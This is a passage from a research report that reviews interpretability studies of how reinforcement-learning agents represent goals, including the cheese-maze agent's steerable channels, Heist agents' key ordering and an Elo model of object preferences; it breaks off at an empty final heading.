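Recurrent agents can also build up spatial information in their own memory, without a separate network for tracking position. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to cross virtual copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement and found walls by bumping into them. They reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never visited.

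The agents' memory contained a rough map. A decoder given only an agent's final memory could partly reconstruct which areas near the agent's path were open floor. The overlap with the true floor plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same path.

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether such a map was useful by transferring one agent's memory to another. The first agent travelled from a starting point to a goal. The second, trained separately to start with the first agent's final memory, then made the same journey. On a measure of path efficiency, where 100% means always succeeding by the shortest route, the first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%. The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed areas that the first had never entered. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower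 than one with a transferred memory. The transferred memory also helped on the return journey, which suggests that it held more than a list of moves.

The transplant made the route shorter but did not change the destination. These agents receive the goal's coordinates at every step, and their reward depends on progress towards those coordinates, so they can be redirected by changing the input. The experiment shows that reward can produce a useful map in an agent that already has a goal input. This result may depend on the agent's senses, since the researchers found no convincing evidence of maps when they tried to decode them from agents with a depth camera.

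### A foraging agent without a goal input

ForageWorld, an environment that Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, comes closer to the question of whether a goal can form without a place built for it. The agent lives on a 96 × 96 grid but sees only a 9 × 11 window around itself. It has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and every episode has a new layout. The reward at each step is

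R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)),

where sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The agent therefore earns most when all four levels are above 5. Neither the reward nor any input specifies which patch of food to visit.

The trained agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to patches they had found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 choices of which patch to return to. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen more food, and tended to avoid those where they had met more predators. An agent that behaves like this must retain some information about places it has visited, because the patches are often out of sight.

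A linear probe could decode the agent's position from its recurrent state, including where it had been and where it would be 50 to 100 steps later. But here too the designers had helped, by training the network to predict its current position relative to its starting point as well as to earn reward. When they trained it on the reward alone, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones.

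Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later article also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, call the prediction of future positions a strong indicator of planning. They acknowledge that behaviour alone makes it very hard to tell whether an agent is planning a route or deciding where to go from moment to moment. The probe does not settle this, because habit alone could make later positions predictable. To find out, researchers would have to edit the memory and see whether the agent went to a different patch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no such experiment. It would be harder than swapping Banino's goal code, since researchers would first have to locate where, if anywhere, the network represents the patch the agent is heading for.

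## The maze agent and the location of its target

The maze agent has no input for its goal, so an experimenter who wants to redirect it must first find activations that carry information about where it is heading. Mini and colleagues found some candidates about halfway through the network, and could send the agent to many new places, though not all, by editing them. The network was one of fifteen that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and in its training mazes the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

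### Cheese or corner

The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and the agent always starts in the bottom left corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. By the end of training, the agent reliably reached the cheese. When the cheese was outside its training location, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as described earlier, though in some mazes it went to neither.

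The agent has to choose only where the two routes part, at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to predict the result from three distances:

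- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

This was correct in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, which removed more than a third of the errors. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

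The third distance is the surprising one, because cheese just behind a wall may be close in the picture but many steps away, and the discounted return depends only on the steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the agent partly by being visually close. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886) and a regression cannot easily separate their effects. They report in the paper that their conclusions held in a second set of 10,000 mazes, but in the comments under their original online post they wrote that this distance was not predictive in some regressions on that set. The effect of the number of steps is better supported. When the researchers compared mazes with a short and a long route to the cheese but the same straight-line distances, the agent was far less likely to take the long route.

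The paper takes these results as evidence that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. But a single scoring rule that weighs cheese against the corner could also produce predictable choices, so predictability alone does not show that the network has several goals. Members of the team sketched such a rule. It rewards the agent at every step for being near the corner, adds a fixed bonus for cheese, discounts later rewards, and omits the fact that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that it would fit the details but had not tested it.

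### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, noticed that channel 55 in a middle layer had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent slightly less inclined to seek cheese and had no other visible effect. The team inspected all 128 channels in the layer by eye and picked out eleven that followed the cheese in this way. This method is a reasonable way to find such channels, but it could miss any that carry the same information less visibly.

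To test what these channels do, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. They did this in 200 mazes and checked whether the most probable move at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The 40% is not a success rate, because a change in the cheese's position should not always change the agent's move. The agent should make the same move if the old and new positions are down the same branch, and the position may make no difference if the agent was heading for the corner anyway. The 11% is more of a problem for the idea that the channels carry only the cheese's position, because it should have been zero if that were true.

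A second measure gave weaker results. For 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much the replacement changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These numbers are all small, partly because most squares in a maze are corridors or dead ends, where the choice of target makes little difference to the next move. As the researchers expected, the position of the cheese matters for the eleven channels and not for the others. But the eleven also changed behaviour more than the random channels did when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves. That could be part of the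 explanation, but the channels must also vary with something other than the cheese's position, such as the walls around it, or they would not have changed behaviour when the cheese was in the same place.

### Moving the target with one activation

If later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, an experimenter should be able to move the agent's target by setting an activation elsewhere in the channel to a large positive number. The maze has 25 columns and the channel has 16, so a target in column 20 of the maze corresponds to 20 × 16/25 = 12.8, or roughly column 13 of the channel. Mini and colleagues set the activation at the chosen position to +5.5 at every step and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent's input image still showed the cheese in its real location.

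The agent often walked to the chosen spot, even when it had to pass the cheese. The edit specified only a location, and the rest of the network computed the route, as would be expected if the edit changed the agent's target.

The effect of an edit varies among the eleven channels. In the original post, Mini and colleagues report that the same edit had much the same effect in channel 88 as in channel 55, but in channel 42 it affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze. They did not know how the later layers used any of these channels.

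To measure how well the edit works, the researchers used what they call the normalised path probability. For a direct route of n steps from the start to the target, this is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)]^(1/n),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent makes the correct move a from square s. Suppose a route has four steps and the agent makes the right move with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of walking the whole route without a mistake is their product, 0.36. The normalised score is the fourth root of this, 0.78. Taking the root makes it possible to compare routes of different lengths, because a route where every step has probability 0.9 scores 0.9 whether it has four steps or forty.

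For 13 × 13 mazes, the edit to channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all possible targets. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 raised it to 0.695. The score is an average probability per step of the direct route, not the share of attempts that succeed. If each step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% with 0.695. The score ignores arrivals after a detour, so the success rate could be much higher. The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes for this test, so it could not draw the agent away from the target.

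### Where the edit fails

The agent was hardest to redirect to places far from its usual route between the bottom left and top right corners. Mini and colleagues used seven of the channels and plotted the score against the number of steps between the target and this route. The score was about 0.9 for targets on the route, below 0.3 for those 25 steps away, and about 0.2 beyond that, which is what an agent choosing among the five actions at random would score.

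The high scores on the route overstate the edit's effect, because the agent would probably have gone that way anyway. The researchers therefore divided each score by the unedited agent's score for the same target. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped on average. For the most distant targets, the edit seems to have weakened the agent's tendency to head for the corner without giving it much ability to reach the target.

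In the comments on Mini and colleagues' post, one of the researchers gave a rough estimate for the other two corners of the largest mazes. They expected the edit to succeed about half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right, though nobody had run the statistics.

Activations copied from real mazes also failed to redirect the agent reliably, so the failures probably don't occur only because a single activation of +5.5 is too unlike what the network normally produces. When the researchers copied the eleven channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right. The trained agent also tends to ignore real cheese far from the top right corner, so some of these failures may come from a preference that the edit doesn't change.

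Moving the real cheese to the target square, which is the fairest comparison, worked better than any edit the researchers tried. They conclude that the network must also track the cheese outside the eleven channels. The shape of the edit could also matter, since real cheese produces a patch of activations instead of a single high number. But in an earlier test, replacing all the other values in channel 55 with a uniform negative number steered the agent about as well as changing one activation. This suggests that the rest of the channel adds little, which makes the researchers' explanation more likely.

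When the team averaged the redirection scores over 100 mazes, they were higher in small mazes than in large ones. Turner, who supervised the project, had earlier had the impression that the agent was harder to redirect in small mazes. The scores may be higher there only because a small maze has few squares far from the agent's usual route.

### The cheese and top-right vectors

The team's other method adds or subtracts a whole pattern of activations. One such pattern, the cheese vector, is the difference between the agent's activations in the same maze with and without cheese.

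To make a top-right vector, they opened a corridor to the extreme top right of the maze and compared the result with the original:

v_top-right = a(maze with corridor) − a(original maze).

In both cases, they took the activations from the same middle layer with the agent on its starting square. They then added or subtracted the same vector at every later step.

On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. The activations change once the agent moves, so the subtraction is no longer exact and might not have worked elsewhere in the maze. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of a similar size made the agent move somewhat incoherently, which shows that the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network.

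The idea for the top-right vector came from Grietzer's observation that the agent was more attracted to the top right when it could get closer to the corner. In some mazes the unedited agent stopped in a dead end short of the corner, and adding the vector made it go to the corner instead. In one maze, Turner found that adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding all of it had a strong one. Adding the vector at twenty times its normal size made the agent's moves senseless.

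Each vector worked in only one direction:

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | no change in cheese-seeking | the agent mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | the agent is more attracted to the corner | no reduction in corner-seeking |

When the researchers subtracted the first and added the second at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They had expected the two edits to interfere with each other.

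Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector might remove the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the picture, while adding it would only strengthen a signal that was already clear. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with cheese in the same place, even if the walls are different. It did, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. In a third it did not, so the explanation is a good approximation but incomplete.

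A similar explanation might work for the top-right vector. Adding it could supply the signs of an open corridor, and subtracting it would do nothing because the original maze has no such corridor to remove. Turner found that the vector often transferred between mazes, but one taken from a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes occupy the middle of the picture, surrounded by wall, so we would expect this result if the vector marks a place in the picture. Turner does not offer the corridor explanation and describes the difference between adding and subtracting as a puzzle. The paper suggests instead that the network represents how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises that priority.

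The pattern has at least one exception. In a network trained with cheese in the top right 6 × 6 squares, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the maze that Turner tried. The signal for cheese may have been weaker there to begin with, but nobody seems to have checked.

### From the cheese's position to the next move

A researcher outside the team later examined the last convolutional layer of the same network to find out how the agent ends up at the corner. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese went up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels whose activations changed a lot between them.

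Channel 121 stood out because its activations added up to about 36 in the two examples where the agent needed to go up, and to between 1 and 10 in six others. In mazes with cheese in the training region, when the total was above 30, the route to the cheese almost always went up, and so did the agent. With cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up about 95% of the time when the total was this high, but up was usually the way to the corner. Another channel showed the same pattern for moves to the right. When it was highly active in mazes with cheese outside the training region, the agent went right 98% of the time, but this led to the cheese in only 33% of cases.

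To test whether channel 121 affects the agent's moves, the researcher put the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes and set the channel to zero. The agent then found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. This shows that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but not that it belongs to a separate goal of reaching the top right corner. Going up is seldom useful in these mazes, so removing any tendency to do so should help.

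The result narrows down where the error arises. Halfway through the network, the eleven channels track the cheese even when it is outside the training region. By the last convolutional layer, some channels instead favour the moves that lead to the corner. The network can therefore represent the cheese's position correctly and still send the agent elsewhere. Some mechanism between these layers must determine whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, but neither study identified it. It may be spread over many channels. When the researcher set sixteen of the most relevant channels in the last layer to zero, the agent's moves changed considerably, but in the maze shown it would still have gone to the cheese.

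### The other fourteen networks

Langosco and colleagues had trained the fifteen networks in the same way except for the region where the cheese could appear, which ranged from a single square in the top right corner to the top right 15 × 15 squares. Comparing them shows what happens as the target's position becomes more variable under the same reward.

The network trained with cheese in one square ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. The network trained with cheese in a 2 × 2 region rarely moved towards cheese elsewhere. Mini and colleagues repeated their regression for the remaining thirteen networks, using about 550 mazes for each. In all thirteen, the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was more steps from the decision square or farther from the top right corner. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was negative, as expected, in nine networks,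 zero in three and positive in one.

Before testing the cheese vector on the other networks, Turner recorded an 80% probability that it would clearly work on at least seven of the fourteen. It worked on all of them except the one that ignored cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the 2 × 2 network and less clean for the 14 × 14 network. The method therefore does not depend on an accident in one network's training. Even the agent trained with a wide range of cheese positions, in the 15 × 15 region, sometimes went to the top right corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

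These networks are consistent with the earlier example of the two corridors, where only the agent whose cheese moved had to represent the cheese's position. But all the published results for the single-activation edit come from the 5 × 5 network, so it is unclear whether the other networks have channels that are as easy to find and control.

### What people expected beforehand

Before the team published its results, Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under his online name, TurnTrout, asking readers to record their forecasts. (Shard theory is the view that training produces several goals, each active in different situations.) Such forecasts are useful because, in hindsight, it can seem obvious that a network that has to find cheese would have activations that encode where the cheese is.

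Five readers estimated the probability that the team would easily be able to send the agent to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of activations. They answered 1%, 10%, 15%, 35% and 40%, so success did not seem obvious to most of them. The team edited a single activation, about 0.003% of its layer, which was well within the limit. It is debatable whether the edit worked on a wide enough range of places to count.

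Another reader was 75% confident that the team would succeed less than a third of the time in sending the agent to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes, even if it edited up to 10% of activations. By the rough estimates above, this prediction was wrong for the top left and correct for the bottom right.

Readers disagreed even more about what the network would contain. Four of them gave probabilities ranging from 0.5% to 80% that it would have a single objective that it plans to achieve.

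The reader who said 0.5% also anticipated the main dispute about the results. TurnTrout had asked whether some influences on the agent's decisions would be stored in an obvious form, such as an activation that represents where the agent is trying to go. The reader answered 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, but 15% for the inputs to the final layers. The reader also gave about a 12% chance that the team could change what the agent was trying to do without harming its ability to solve mazes, unless the change amounted to "editing where it perceives the cheese".

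### A new goal, or cheese in the wrong place?

Mini and colleagues call what they found "retargetable goal representations". When they published the first results, a commenter asked why they considered channel 55 part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese rather than simply its belief about where the cheese is. The commenter pointed out that moving the cheese should change that belief, and the channel does change when the cheese moves.

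In the discussion under Mini and colleagues' post, the team gave two replies. One was that the distinction is less sharp than it seems. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. Making the agent "think" the cheese is somewhere else therefore counts as changing part of the motivation. Any motivation must eventually consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation individually, so it is unsurprising that one of them only records a position.

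The other reply was that channels 42, 55 and 88 all contain the cheese's position, but each seems to encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42 has different effects from editing channel 88, which supports this. But the difference shows that later layers use the channels differently, which could be true even if each channel contains only a position.

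The commenter accepted that motivation must be built from simpler parts, but argued that editing beliefs, while perhaps enough to control an agent that only walks to cheese, would be a poor way to make a more capable agent perform a certain kind of task, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. The experimenter could not reliably predict which false beliefs would lead to that behaviour. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent that allow such control. The researcher who replied agreed, and said the aim was mainly to understand how motivation is structured in trained networks.

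The two sides therefore agree on much of what the edit does but disagree about what to call it. In this report's terms, the edit often changes the target, since the agent goes to a different place and finds its own way there. It seems to do this by changing the agent's representation of where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than to a desire. The edit does not change the objective. An experimenter has to choose a new position for each maze, and nothing in the results suggests that the agent has stopped seeking cheese in general.

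Several results suggest that the eleven channels contain the position of one candidate target, which a later part of the network may or may not pursue. The channels mark the cheese even in mazes where the agent goes to the corner, so they cannot simply encode where the agent is heading. The agent often ignores an edit that puts the candidate somewhere unpromising, as it would ignore real cheese there. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as removing the cheese from the image.

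The position of the edited layer also matters, because convolutional layers pass information across the picture a little at a time. At this layer, cheese in the top left corner can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel. In a large maze, the activations around the cheese cannot yet depend on where a distant agent is or on the whole route between the agent and the cheese, so they are unlikely to contain a decision about whether to go to the cheese.

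Another commenter on Mini and colleagues' post suggested investigating this further by subtracting the cheese vector at different layers. Subtracting it from the picture itself would delete the cheese, so the subtraction should keep working for as long as the network is still interpreting the picture. The layer where it stops working would be where the agent has started to plan its moves. The test might not find a sharp boundary, because a network can interpret one part of the picture while it is already planning in another, but it would show how far into the network the effect persists.

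In the maze, it is difficult to tell from the agent's behaviour whether an edit changed the cheese's position or its value. As far as anyone has shown, the network uses the cheese's position only to approach it, and the maze has nothing like the lamp in the corridor, which would reveal the difference. Reaching the cheese also ended every training episode, so the agent never had to learn what to do once it was there, and its behaviour at an empty target square is weak evidence of what it "expected" to find.

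If an agent has several kinds of target, researchers can try to change which one it chooses without moving any of them. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the search for cheese channels to such an agent.

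## Choosing between several targets

That study is a master's thesis that Jonathan Shock supervised at the University of Cape Town. Its agent plays Heist, a maze game in which the agent must collect keys to open locked doors and reach a gem. Several objects may be within reach at once, so something in the network must determine which one the agent goes for first.

### Keys in a fixed order

A Heist level has up to three keys, each for a lock of the same colour. The agent needs the blue key first, then the green, then the red, before it can take the gem. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes the game as a sequence of sub-goals the agent has to solve to reach the gem. Only the gem earns reward (10 points), so the keys are useful only for reaching it.

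The Cape Town researchers trained a convolutional network on Heist with PPO for about 800 million steps. They used five convolutional layers instead of the usual fifteen to have fewer to analyse. This smaller network failed to learn the game from a fixed set of levels, so they trained it on an unlimited supply of new ones. The trained agent's average reward was 9.99, so it almost always reached the gem.

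The next test used a cross-shaped maze with a different object in each of the four arms and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem for the full reward, but in 93% of trials it fetched the blue key first. In ordinary levels that have a blue key, fetching it first is always right, so training gave the agent no reason to check for a lock. The agent had learned to pursue objects that never earned reward, and it kept pursuing them when they were no longer useful.

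### Changing the choice with one number

To see how the network represents the four objects, the researchers recorded a single walk through a T-shaped maze. At every step, they placed each object in turn at the end of the route and measured the average activation of each channel. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, at a different level for each. The researchers did not find separate channels for the blue key and the gem, comparable to the channels in the maze agent that follow the cheese.

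These levels also rose and fell together during the walk, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers measured. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared code than they seem, because the four versions of the walk differed by only one object and most of what changed the activations was the same in all of them. The consistent gaps between the objects' levels are more informative.

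If the level of activation marks the current target, shifting the level might change the target. The researchers added the same constant c to every activation in a layer,

a′ = a + c,

and tried many values of c in the cross-shaped maze. These were the most successful:

| Layer edited | Constant added | First object collected | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | blue key | 93% |
| Late convolutional layer | +4.8 | green key | 94% |
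| Late convolutional layer | −5.8 | red key | 52% |
| Second-stage convolutional layer | +0.30 | red key | 75% |
| Second-stage convolutional layer | +0.40 | gem | 12% |
| First convolutional layer | best value found | gem | 50% |

The agent still found its way through the maze, although with the largest constants it more often collected nothing. The researchers' other methods, including vectors for particular objects, such as the cheese vector, worked much less well.

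A single constant contains no information about where the green key is, so the network has to find the key itself. This edit therefore comes closer to changing the agent's evaluation than moving the cheese's position does. The researchers varied where each object lay within its arm, but if the green key was always in the same arm, a constant that favoured one direction would have had the same effect. Swapping the objects between arms would rule this out.

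The method is also hard to use because the researchers could not predict which constant would lead to which object. Targeting the red key required a negative constant in one layer and a positive one in another.

### Activations that track progress

The researchers looked for an explanation in how activations change over an episode. In the channels that varied most, the average activation jumped each time the agent collected an object. In one channel it rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 near the end. A map of this channel showed strongly negative activations along the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. Once the agent collected an object, the activations around that object's location returned to nearly zero.

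Adding a positive constant therefore makes the layer look as it would later in the level, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. If the edit works this way, the agent still follows its usual order but starts from the wrong point, which would be more like a false belief about its progress than a new preference for green keys. Checking whether the agent ever returns for the blue key would help distinguish these explanations, since only an agent that simply preferred green would have a reason to go back for it.

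This explanation fits the green key better than the red one. A larger positive constant should imitate a still later stage, when the red key is next. But in the late layer, the agent chose the red key most often with a negative constant. The researchers suggest that some kind of wraparound effect may be involved, but say they are uncertain.

In a second, more direct test of the map, the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went to the fourth arm in every trial. The maze had not changed, so the agent could still have walked anywhere. When the researchers moved the objects to different arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to get this result every time, and leaving out one of those 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

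Zeroing these activations provides the best causal evidence in the thesis, because zero is a normal value for them. But the edit selects locations, so an experimenter who wanted the agent to pursue the green key would first have to find the key, then zero the activations in the other three arms. This leaves the agent with only one candidate, so the test shows how to remove a target from consideration but not how the network ranks those that remain.

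The researchers also trained probes to predict which object was next and which way the agent should move:

| Layer | Next object | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Second-stage convolutional | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Third-stage convolutional | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Fourth-stage convolutional | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected | 76.8% | 67.3% |
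| Third fully connected | 20.4% | 21.1% |

They conclude that the network first identifies its target and then works out how to get there. The figures support at most a gradual shift from one to the other, because the probe predicts direction about as well in the third convolutional stage as in the first fully connected layer. The probe for the next object may only be detecting which keys remain. The direction probe fails in the final layer, which is odd because the agent chooses its moves well. It may be the wrong kind of probe for that layer.

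Each channel may mix several signals that could be separated by describing the activations differently. To test this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. The features were no more specialised than the channels, and a single feature could still draw the agent to different objects depending on how strongly the researchers activated it. However, most successful edits to single channels or features used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they may rely on connections that have little effect when the agent plays normally.

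All of these results come from one game and one unusually small network, mostly at a single point in its training. The map of negative regions also appeared at other points, but the channels involved changed. A larger network might solve the same problem differently.

### Objects the agent never had to choose between

In Heist levels, the agent must reach its targets in a set order. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead studied agents whose training had never rewarded one choice of object over another. Their agents trained in 8 × 8 mazes with one goal object, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for each earlier step. The object had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), so there were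 twelve possible goals.

Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the twelve goals for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of eight red or black goals. They left out blue in the second stage because it would have duplicated red, since each is a single colour channel in the image. This gave 12 agents with one fixed reward and 96 whose reward rule changed once, for a total of 108.

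After training, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects. They added the colour green and two new shapes to make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. They counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Most of these objects had never earned the agent any reward, and some had colours or shapes it had never seen.

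### One score for each object

An agent in this position could behave erratically, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

For example, suppose an agent chooses a red cross over a red ring in 75% of episodes, and the red ring over a black ring in 75%. Odds of three to one correspond to a gap of about 191 points, so the three objects could have scores of 382, 191 and 0. The 382-point gap between the red cross and the black ring corresponds to odds of nine to one, so the scores predict that the agent will choose the red cross over the black ring in 90% of episodes. If it chose the black ring most of the time, no set of scores could fit all three results.

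Brown and Young also treated "neither object" as a competitor and set its score to zero, so an agent ignores an object with a negative score more often than it reaches it. On average, the agents did not pursue most objects.

The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs and tested on the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. This figure covers all 298 agents, including 190 trained with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. It excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

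These agents chose consistently, but consistent choices do not show that an agent contains a separate goal. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that, in a fully predictable world, we can always construct a consistent ranking by placing whatever an agent did above whatever it did not do. Brown and Young's result is more informative than that, because scores fitted to some pairs predicted choices in others. But a very simple mechanism could also produce it. Suppose a network has one filter that responds to red and another that responds to crosses, and it adds the two responses at each place and moves towards the largest total. Its choices would fit a single ranking very well, but the only things inside it that we could call a goal would be the detectors that steer it.

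Brown and Young measured only the agents' behavior. Deciding between these possibilities would take experiments on the activations, and even those might not be enough, because Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

### Why shape outweighs colour

When a red cross is the only object in every maze, seeking red things and seeking crosses earn the same reward, so the agent's later preferences depend on which feature the network learns more readily. Brown and Young measured this by averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature. Agents trained on an object generally later preferred things of the same shape over things of the same colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest.

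One proposed explanation for the general pattern is the architecture, since earlier studies had found that convolutional networks tend to classify objects by shape. Agents trained on black objects, which were the same colour as the maze walls, generalised by shape instead. The pattern has exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

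### How early goals persist

Brown and Young found that an agent usually kept some of its old preferences after its first goal stopped earning reward. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross went for crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. The same was true on average across the agents trained in two stages.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also interfered with learning the second. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. It could already reach the new goal by heading for red, so it had little need to learn about crosses. This resembles an effect in animals that psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound that accompanies the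 light.

As a result, when the goals share a feature, reversing the order of training can change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The model replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes. If φ is a list of ones and zeros recording which features an object has, the object's value is

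v = φ · S w,

and the predicted probability of reaching it, when it is the only object, is e^v / (1 + e^v). The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others.

To simulate a stage of training, the model adjusts w by gradient ascent, much as PPO adjusts a network, to make the agent likelier to reach its goal. An extra term discourages complete certainty, so the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches a ceiling, 1/τ. If a stage runs until it stops, the result is

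w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · S w) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The model calculates how far the goal's value falls below the ceiling and divides that shortfall among the goal's features. It leaves other features unchanged unless S links them to the goal's features.

A simplified case shows how this produces the effects that Brown and Young observed. Suppose all features start at zero, gain value equally fast and do not affect one another, and the ceiling on the total value of a goal's features is 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red cross, red already supplies 1 of the 2 points needed. The model splits the missing point equally between red and cross, so red rises to 1.5 and cross only to 0.5.

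| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Reversing the training order makes the agent prefer the other shape.

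The real model also has to capture differences between features. With the S that Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as it raises the value of red. Training on a red diamond raises the value of red about a quarter more than it raises the value of diamonds, which matches the exception described above. The fitted ceiling is about 1.43, equivalent to an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

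They compared the model with simpler ones, using a measure of the mismatch between predicted and observed probabilities (the KL divergence, for which 0 is perfect):

| Prediction method | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 |
| Uses both goals but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

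Training history clearly matters, because a model that leaves out the first goal predicts choices much less accurately. Accounting for order improves the predictions very little overall, though order has a large effect on some agents. For 87.7% of pairs, the full model correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.0%.

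Predicting the effects of a kind of training that the model was not fitted to is a harder test. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The mismatch was 0.185, about half the 0.378 that results from treating every outcome as equally likely. The model still requires data on how similar agents behave, because 57 parameters, including those in S, are fitted to observed choices.

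Each agent had a single training run, and all used the same small architecture, so the strength of particular features may differ in other networks. The ten numbers in w summarise behaviour. Nobody has found activations that correspond to them, so an experimenter cannot edit them inside the network.

### Giving an agent a new route preference

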